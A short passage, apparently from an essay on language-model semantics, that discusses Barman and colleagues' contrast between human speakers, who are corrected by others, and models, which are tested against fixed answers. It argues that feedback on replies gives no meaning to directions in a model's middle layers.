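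Barman and colleagues distinguish the two cases because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model is tested against a fixed list of answers. In practice the difference is smaller, since users often correct chatbots and companies train later versions on people's ratings. But this feedback applies only to the words in the reply, so it doesn't give a meaning to a direction in a middle layer, for which English has no conventions.
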